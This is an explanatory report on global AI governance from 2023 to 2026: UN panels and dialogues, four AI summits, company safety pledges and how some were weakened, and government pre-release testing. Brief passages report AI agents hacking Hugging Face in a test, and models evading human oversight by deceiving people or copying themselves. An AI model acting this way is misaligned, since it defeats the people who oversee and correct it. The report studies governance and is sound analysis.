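The Global Dialogue's first session opened with speeches and a presentation of the panel's report, followed by statements from ministers. Four thematic discussions covered the opportunities and wider implications of AI; the divide between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy systems; and human rights and human oversight. By the co-chairs' count, more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries. That would mean about 30 of the UN's 193 members were absent, although Tanner and colleagues describe the session as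 the first AI forum at which all 193 met with companies and civil society. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

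Governments split this way because few of them have a company that builds frontier models. Most can do little at home about the safety of those models, but they can ask for access to computing power and training. A body that offered only inspections would give them little reason to join. China has built its AI diplomacy around this demand for access, while the United States sent a different message to Geneva.

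The United States took part at working level, although it had voted against the panel. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deploying the technology in ways that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's senior official for digital policy, stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

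At a briefing in New York on 31 July, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI (China Daily, 2026) and presented China's new organisation in Shanghai as a complement to it. He said that too much regulation would stifle innovation and too little would expose societies to AI's dangers.

Readers of the panel's scientific report still had different priorities. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who attended several of that week's meetings in Geneva, emphasized its finding that countries are now divided by their power to shape AI as well as their access to it. In her commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), she also listed export controls on advanced chips among the new barriers. The EU's speaker had valued the panel as a protection against weak safety standards.

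Guterres proposed an AI child safety pledge, asked for guaranteed access for developing countries and wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's remit.

The session's formal product was a summary by the two co-chairs. It recorded recurring themes, such as closing the divide between countries, protecting children and human rights, and cooperating internationally, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so it commits them to nothing, even politically. At a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, some experts saw the session as the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the session's debate abstract and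 could not see where it would lead.

### What leaders asked for in September 2026

The next large gathering was the opening of the General Assembly's 81st session in New York. Over the summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. On 21 September the Scientific Panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI.

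In his farewell address on 22 September, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

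In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted governments to go much further. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement and campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. He called on individual countries to require licences before companies develop or release powerful systems, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt AI that improves itself. Countries could adopt these measures without waiting for a new international body.

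For any plan to restrain frontier developers, Trump's refusal matters more than the 22 signatures because the companies with the strongest models are American. The executives' requests went further than Trump's position, but a company can support common testing standards without accepting an outside inspector.

### The second session, New York, May 2027

The Dialogue meets again in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The panel should have its first comprehensive report ready that year, according to the United Nations (2026). The co-chairs of the second session must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which their predecessors did not have to do. These understandings would be the first outcome of the process that governments had agreed among themselves, although they would not be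 binding.

Camelli and de Mooij wanted governments to be more ambitious, and in January 2026 they proposed a "roadmap" with six annexes, to be worked out over the first two sessions. One annex would contain a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds above which developers must disclose information. Another would compare options for coordinating the existing institutions. A future inspectorate could use the testing framework as its standard, but governments would first have to negotiate it, and the divided committee vote of November 2026 suggests that would be hard.

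The understandings reached in New York will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues expect the review to coincide with the May meeting, but the UN General Assembly assigned the review to its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Governments may decide during that review whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue, more than a year before the current panel members' terms end on 11 February 2029.

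## What governments signed at the four AI summits

Six days after Guterres launched his advisory body in October 2023, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits are separate from the UN, and each host government sets the agenda and sends the invitations. Countries that accept the final text sign it, but none of the texts is binding.

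| Summit | Text | Signatories | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No |
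| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people attended the first summit, including ministers, company executives and academics. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Its signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. People might misuse a model, or a model might act against its developers' intentions and beyond their control.

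The signatories agreed on an agenda of identifying shared safety risks, building a common scientific understanding of them, and developing national policies in response. Those policies would include ways to evaluate models, tools for safety testing and more openness from frontier developers. Countries would collaborate "as appropriate" and might take different approaches. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

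Some participants wanted to go much further, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Several thought governments would eventually have to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that developers should have to prove some models safe before deploying them, or that governments should test models during training. One proposal was to limit how often a model could fail or surprise its users, with governments measuring this by reproducible methods. The participants agreed to return to these ideas in South Korea and France.

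### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit. The leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU agreed on a declaration, with an annex on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from a larger group issued a longer statement the next day. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts.

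The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", but the ministers still described the dangers more precisely than governments had at Bletchley. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could give terrorists or other non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

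The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their text comes closer than any other summit text to a rule that an inspector could apply, because an inspector could measure a model against a threshold.

China signed none of the Seoul texts, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the developers' voluntary pledges there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, also did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

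### Paris, February 2025

France chaired the third summit with India and drew participants from more than 100 countries. The statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, sets six priorities:

- wider access to AI;
- open, ethical and trustworthy systems;
- innovation without excessive market concentration;
- good effects on jobs;
- environmental sustainability;
- better coordination of international governance.

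Founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories praised the first two summits, noted the voluntary commitments from them and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". That is the statement's only use of the word "risk", while the Bletchley Declaration uses it 18 times, counting compounds such as "risk-based". The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to develop them.

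The United States did not immediately say why it had not signed, according to a news report from Paris by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the United Kingdom would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government also complained that the text did too little to define global governance or to address national security. The two governments therefore probably had quite different objections to the document.

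### New Delhi, February 2026

India organised the fourth summit around seven themes, which it called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration appeared late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. The declaration was the first summit text since Bletchley that China, the United States and the United Kingdom all signed.

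The governments that signed the New Delhi declaration agreed to very little. The text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories mostly "take note" of initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without adopting it. They took note of a charter on spreading access to AI, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another, a network of scientific institutions and a set of principles for retraining workers. They also recognised a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

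The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks and how to address them. In New Delhi, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

### Why the subject changed

Access to AI was on the agenda from the start. The Bletchley signatories wanted to help developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure, and the Seoul ministers wanted to share the benefits of AI fairly. The material on severe risk, however, disappeared between Seoul and Paris. Investment became more prominent mainly in the announcements around the summits. In Paris, President Macron reported private pledges of nearly €110 billion for AI in France, and Fortune credited the New Delhi summit with a $200 billion boost in its headline.

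France planned the Paris summit's broader agenda before President Trump took office, three weeks before the meeting, so the change of government in Washington does not explain it. The Seoul leaders' declaration of May 2024 already used France's name for the meeting, the "AI Action Summit". Trust, safety and security shared only one of the five workstreams in France's plans, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on four possible institutions for frontier AI. The new US administration also refused to sign the Paris statement, so the statement is unlikely to have been a concession to it.

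Trump's return explains more about New Delhi. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their support for the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. The New Delhi text doesn't mention the panel, the dialogue or the UN, and it stresses national sovereignty and industry-led measures. The United States endorsed it nine days after voting against the panel's members in the General Assembly. The United States probably wouldn't have signed a stronger text, but India had chosen its seven themes for its own reasons, and most of those themes had nothing to do with frontier safety.

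Wider membership explains the texts of the later summits better than those of the earlier ones. The number of countries doubled between Seoul and Paris and rose by half again in New Delhi, and most of the newcomers have no frontier developer to regulate. But the ministers' group at Seoul had already taken up innovation and inclusivity, though it was slightly smaller than the group at Bletchley. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the 2023 text, so the presence of poorer countries had not prevented a strong statement on risk. The hosts also chose to invite more countries. Their priorities account for most of the change, while wider membership reinforced it and American policy limited what the last text could contain.

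### The International AI Safety Report

The first half of the Bletchley agenda, a shared scientific understanding of the risks, produced a lasting result, a report on the state of the science. The UK's science and technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, to lead it, and all the countries at Bletchley welcomed the plan.

Bengio's team delivered an interim version of the report for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025, two weeks before the Paris summit. It sorted the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, technical failures and wider effects on society, such as disruption to jobs and dependence on a few suppliers. The team published an update in October 2025 because models that reason step by step had advanced quickly. The second full edition came out on 3 February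 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

Governments advise on the International AI Safety Report but do not approve it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the panel gave only technical feedback and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy (Bengio, 2026). China's nominee could therefore criticise a draft without committing Beijing to its conclusions. The arrangement also meant that the writers did not have to negotiate each line with governments.

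China has stayed with the project. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. The state-run newspaper China Daily covered the 2026 edition favourably, reporting that it highlighted China's AI safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. This recognition may have made it easier for Beijing to support a project that began as a British initiative.

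The UN's panel draws on the report, but there is less evidence that the report influences governments. At Seoul, leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies. Neither the Paris statement, signed two weeks after the first full edition appeared, nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions the report, though governments may still use it domestically.

### What became of the promise to build policies

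In the other half of the Bletchley agenda, governments promised to build "respective" policies that could differ with national circumstances. They set no deadline or minimum standard, so a country with almost any AI policy could say it had kept its promise.

Several major policies also predate the promise. According to the chair's summary, participants at Bletchley described China's governance framework, President Biden's executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Biden had signed his order two days before the summit opened. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This did not breach the Bletchley Declaration, which did not oblige the United States to keep any particular rule.

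The Seoul plan for risk thresholds was more specific, and it is the best test of whether the summits could turn shared science into shared policy. It had the backing of a group of ministers and a target date in February 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* called the plan a key next step for the series and described the summits as a natural venue for working towards such agreements. The target date passed, and governments adopted no common thresholds in Paris or New Delhi, while companies continued to set their own.

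Governments left most of the bolder ideas from Bletchley out of the later summit texts. The Seoul ministers did take up outside evaluation of frontier models, and recognised that governments had a growing role in promoting it. None of the later texts gave the voluntary commitments legal force or required developers to prove a model safe before deployment.

### A series with no permanent office

The AI summits have no charter, fixed membership or common budget, and nobody is responsible for reporting whether governments kept their promises. No summit declaration rejected these features. The Bletchley signatories looked forward to meeting again in 2024 and otherwise promised to work through "existing international fora". A permanent office would have required an agreement on who could join, who would pay and how members would vote. Britain held the Bletchley summit less than five months after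 announcing it, and the United States and China would probably have needed much longer to reach such an agreement.

In practice, each host volunteers and pays for its summit, which gives it a good deal of freedom over the agenda. In January 2026, for example, the Swiss Federal Council announced in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it was willing to hold the next summit and had secured funding from its existing budget and third-party contributions. The final decision was due at the New Delhi summit the following month.

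This freedom has made the series less coherent. *The AI Summit Series*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that the summits lost their distinct purpose and came to overlap with other forums as they took on more topics. It recommends returning the focus to advanced AI, with an agenda close to the work of the government safety institutes and a written strategy to guide each host.

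An informal forum can still work. Like the AI summits, the G7 has no permanent secretariat, but the same governments return every year and can ask one another about last year's promises. The AI summits lack that regular membership. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, only 18 also signed a text at each of the next three summits, and those 18 do not include China, the United States or the United Kingdom.

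Counts of the New Delhi Declaration's signatories differ. Fortune counted 88 countries and organisations, the Indian embassy's list has 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an entry in an Indian public information portal, gives 91. Late endorsements probably account for the differences. The declaration has no official depositary to keep the list, as a treaty ordinarily would, and each government publishes its own copy.

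Some governments take non-binding texts seriously when preparing to sign them. A week before the Paris summit, the Council of the European Union asked the member states' ambassadors to formally approve the summit's statement (*Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The summit had no procedure for finding out what signatories did about the statement afterwards.

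*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo that first appeared in January 2025, recommended a hybrid secretariat that governments could build up gradually, so that some staff and knowledge would carry over from one summit to the next without constraining the hosts too much. A year later, the Oxford Martin School (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, found that the series had grown and had named hosts through 2028. But it also found that the series still relied on each host to set the agenda and on an ad hoc secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy.

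A small secretariat could have reminded ministers of the thresholds before Paris and published a list of what each country had done. It could not have made the ministers agree, because France wanted a different kind of summit and the new American government was hostile to regulation. A record of the failure would still have been useful to the next host.

### What informality achieved with China

The best argument for the summits is that they quickly brought China into talks on frontier AI. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, attended the Bletchley summit within five months of Britain announcing it, whereas the UN's Global Dialogue did not meet until three years after Guterres first spoke in favour of an AI agency. China sent a more senior official than Wu, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for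 AI* describes China's participation in the summits as "high-level and productive".

Because the summits were informal, China could take part without accepting an inspector, paying a subscription or recognising anyone's authority. It could also skip a text it disliked and sign the next one. The United States had the same freedom and declined to sign the Paris text. This made it easy to get both countries to attend, but also easy for either to leave.

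The summits also treated China as less than a full partner. The same paper describes two tracks, one for many countries including China and a smaller one for American allies. The Seoul leaders' declaration belonged to the smaller track. Some of the most detailed work on testing therefore went ahead without China, whose developers are closest behind the American ones.

The record since 2023 shows the limits of this approach. China did not join the ministers who described severe risks in Seoul. It signed in Paris without the United States, and both countries signed in New Delhi, where the text did not mention risk. The Bletchley Declaration is still the only summit text on catastrophic AI risk that both have signed. It was valuable as an early sign that they could acknowledge the same dangers, but later summits have not built on it.

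### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, a month after the second session of the UN's Global Dialogue in New York. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the programme and recruit participants. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the meeting and host the 2028 summit, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition* (2026).

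Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the running costs at about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government says it will not let them unduly influence the event.

The Swiss government has noticed the problem of continuity. In July 2026 Albert Rosti, the minister responsible, said Switzerland wanted to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, as NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reported. He did not announce a secretariat. The summit will run back-to-back with the UN's AI for Good meeting, which should help smaller delegations attend both.

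Switzerland's plans have already shifted. When President Guy Parmelin announced the summit in February 2026, he said it would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. The official description from August does not mention international law and names two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

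## Company pledges and government testing institutes that came out of the summits

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, eight voluntary promises by companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The companies promised to set their own risk thresholds for these models. Ministers at the summit wanted common thresholds but never got them.

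Sixteen organisations signed at first, nine of them American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China joined later, bringing the total to 20. The update record on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page dates the additions to 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

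### What the companies promised

According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents, each signatory undertook to:

1. assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and give specific examples;
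3. explain which safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds;
4. in the extreme case, neither develop nor deploy a model if no safeguards could do so;
5. publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

The most far-reaching promise is not to develop or release a model whose risks nobody can contain. It has no exception for what competitors do.

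Each company, however, sets and checks its own thresholds. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why, and they may withhold sensitive commercial information. They must describe how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models.

### The Chinese industry pledge

The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but most of China's leading developers joined a domestic pledge instead. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, an effort led by an industry alliance under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Zhipu signed both this pledge and the Seoul one. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) concluded from the similar wording that the Seoul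 pledge had directly inspired the Chinese text.

Under both pledges, companies promise to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. The Chinese companies also made more detailed promises about data and infrastructure security, and one about open-source releases. They did not commit to red lines at which they would have to stop. Singer suggests that the Chinese government, which wanted AI to boost the economy, may have seen red lines as too restrictive.

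The signatories' alliance updated the pledge in July 2025, and five more companies joined. The new version calls for stronger assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. They also report a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and for the ability to copy themselves, but it has not released the results.

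A Chinese pledge may still have more force than its voluntary status suggests. According to Singer, the same alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese law already requires a security assessment before the release of public AI services that could sway public opinion. But Zhang and colleagues point out that China's rules mainly address content and ordinary security, and much less the catastrophic risks the Seoul signatories had in mind.

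### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories after the deadline and found that ten had not fully kept the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, used the same tracker and classified six signatories as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

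The signatories look better when judged only on whether they had published a policy. In early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by the independent evaluator METR, showed policies from 11 of the 20 signatories, including a draft from xAI. Nvidia later became the twelfth. The table shows the position in December 2025, according to METR.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a frontier safety policy (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
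| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai, and Mistral still had none. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI did publish a framework in July 2025 as an example for developers. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

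The policies are mostly thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the comparison with older industries cannot fully explain the low scores. The scores cover what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The paper's more serious criticism is that phrases such as "may consider" make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word.

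All 20 signatories made the central promise of Seoul, to halt both development and deployment in the extreme case, but fewer followed through on it than on the promise to publish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the 12 policies contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six signatories had policies with both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

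### Promises that companies weakened

Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, with a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It removed that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems, meaning that a developer that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. METR's policy director warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without ever crossing a clear line. The version history in METR's *Published company policies* lists at least four more revisions of the policy since then.

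The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found the same tendency at three other companies. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor was less careful, Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated. These four companies are among the six whose policies had contained both kinds of halting condition.

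Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise is arguable. The signatories had reserved the right to change their approach if they gave reasons, and Anthropic gave some, but they had not reserved the right to build a model with uncontained risks because someone else was building one. Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one developer might only let a less careful one take the lead. But every signatory could make the same argument, which is a good reason not to rely on pledges.

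In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that outsiders can verify. The Future of Life Institute notes that neither proposal defines what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes.

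### No penalty for missing the deadline

Signatories that published nothing by the Paris summit received bad grades from campaigners but faced few other consequences. The commitments contain no penalties or procedure for expelling signatories, and the update record on the UK government page shows additions to the list but no removals. Z.ai and Mistral still earned a little credit in the 2026 index for having signed, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

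Legislators put stronger pressure on companies. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Mistral has, must supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Signing is optional, but developers of the most powerful models who don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

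The pledges thus gave lawmakers something to build on, and the new laws add the penalties the summits lacked. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation in California, and a company that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less.

### Government testing before release

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* recounts that Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, at Bletchley. Four major developers agreed at the summit to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British institute the access they had promised.

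Cooperation improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. They had already agreed to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise and explore staff exchanges. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites two 2024 reports on the tests.

This access has no basis in law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, describes the British arrangement as voluntary and dependent on the laboratories' cooperation. A developer can therefore decide which model to hand over, when, and how much of its inner workings to reveal. Timing matters because a company may use a model widely among its own staff before release, and that use could cause harm before outside testers finish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing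 of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use.

Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, after its mandate narrowed towards national security. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. Both have continued testing, and CAISI has also evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because the model's weights were already public, but by then it was too late to prevent the release.

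### The international network and its joint tests

Governments agreed at Seoul to link the institutes in a network, and its members first met in November 2024. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is the only African member. OpenAI has since proposed such institutes as the basis for a global body.

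The members have published results from three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in 2024. The second, published in June 2025, examined how models behave in different languages. The third, published a month later and led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. The tests were meant to improve testing methods, so the members did not rule on whether any model was safe.

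*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the agent exercise, the automated systems that scored the models' behaviour were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A model could therefore pass in English and behave badly in Kiswahili without the scoring system detecting it. An international inspectorate would need to fix this before it could apply one standard everywhere.

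Adan and colleagues also examined each member's role. In every exercise, the institutes in charge ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Both may have preferred a different role. Still, a member that never runs the tests has to trust the members that do. Canada can probably accept that, but it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting a finding against a Chinese company from tests it did not run, or Washington accepting a Chinese finding against an American one.

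The United States did not take part in the agent exercise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. In late 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By November 2026 they had not published a fourth joint test.

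### Why China is outside, and what it has instead

China had no AI safety institute when the network formed. Andrew Yao, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, had called for one in July 2024 so that China could take part, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as an attempt to gain a place in international discussions.

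CnAISDA calls itself China's counterpart to the safety institutes, but it works differently. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. Its prominent figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leaders credibly claim to have the government's support, but the exact relationship is unclear. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body.

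The association does not appear to test models itself, but several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a think tank under the industry ministry. Their tests range from checking for content that the government considers harmful to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of these evaluations sometimes hard to judge.

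The lack of a central testing body cannot fully explain why China is still outside the network, since Canada and Kenya are members and there is no record of either having run a model in its exercises. Politics probably matters more. Most members are American allies, and testing a model for hacking or weapons knowledge involves methods that a government would hesitate to share with a rival. Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to find it hard to work with the US government, because attitudes in both countries were hawkish and the American administration was more interested in AI's opportunities than in its safety.

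Contact remains limited and informal. CnAISDA can talk to the other institutes, and the ITU report describes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, some of which have used simulated crises to discuss AI safety. Testing methods have also spread without an agreement. Zhang and colleagues cite an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations are converging with American and British ones. Shared methods would make it easier for China to join a common testing scheme, but they do not give either side access to the other's unreleased models.

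### Where voluntary testing stops

The pledges and testing institutes produced gains without needing any legislature's approval. Within about a year of Bletchley, officials in two countries had examined unreleased models from leading developers. The British institute also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so part of its work would survive even if a future government closed the institute.

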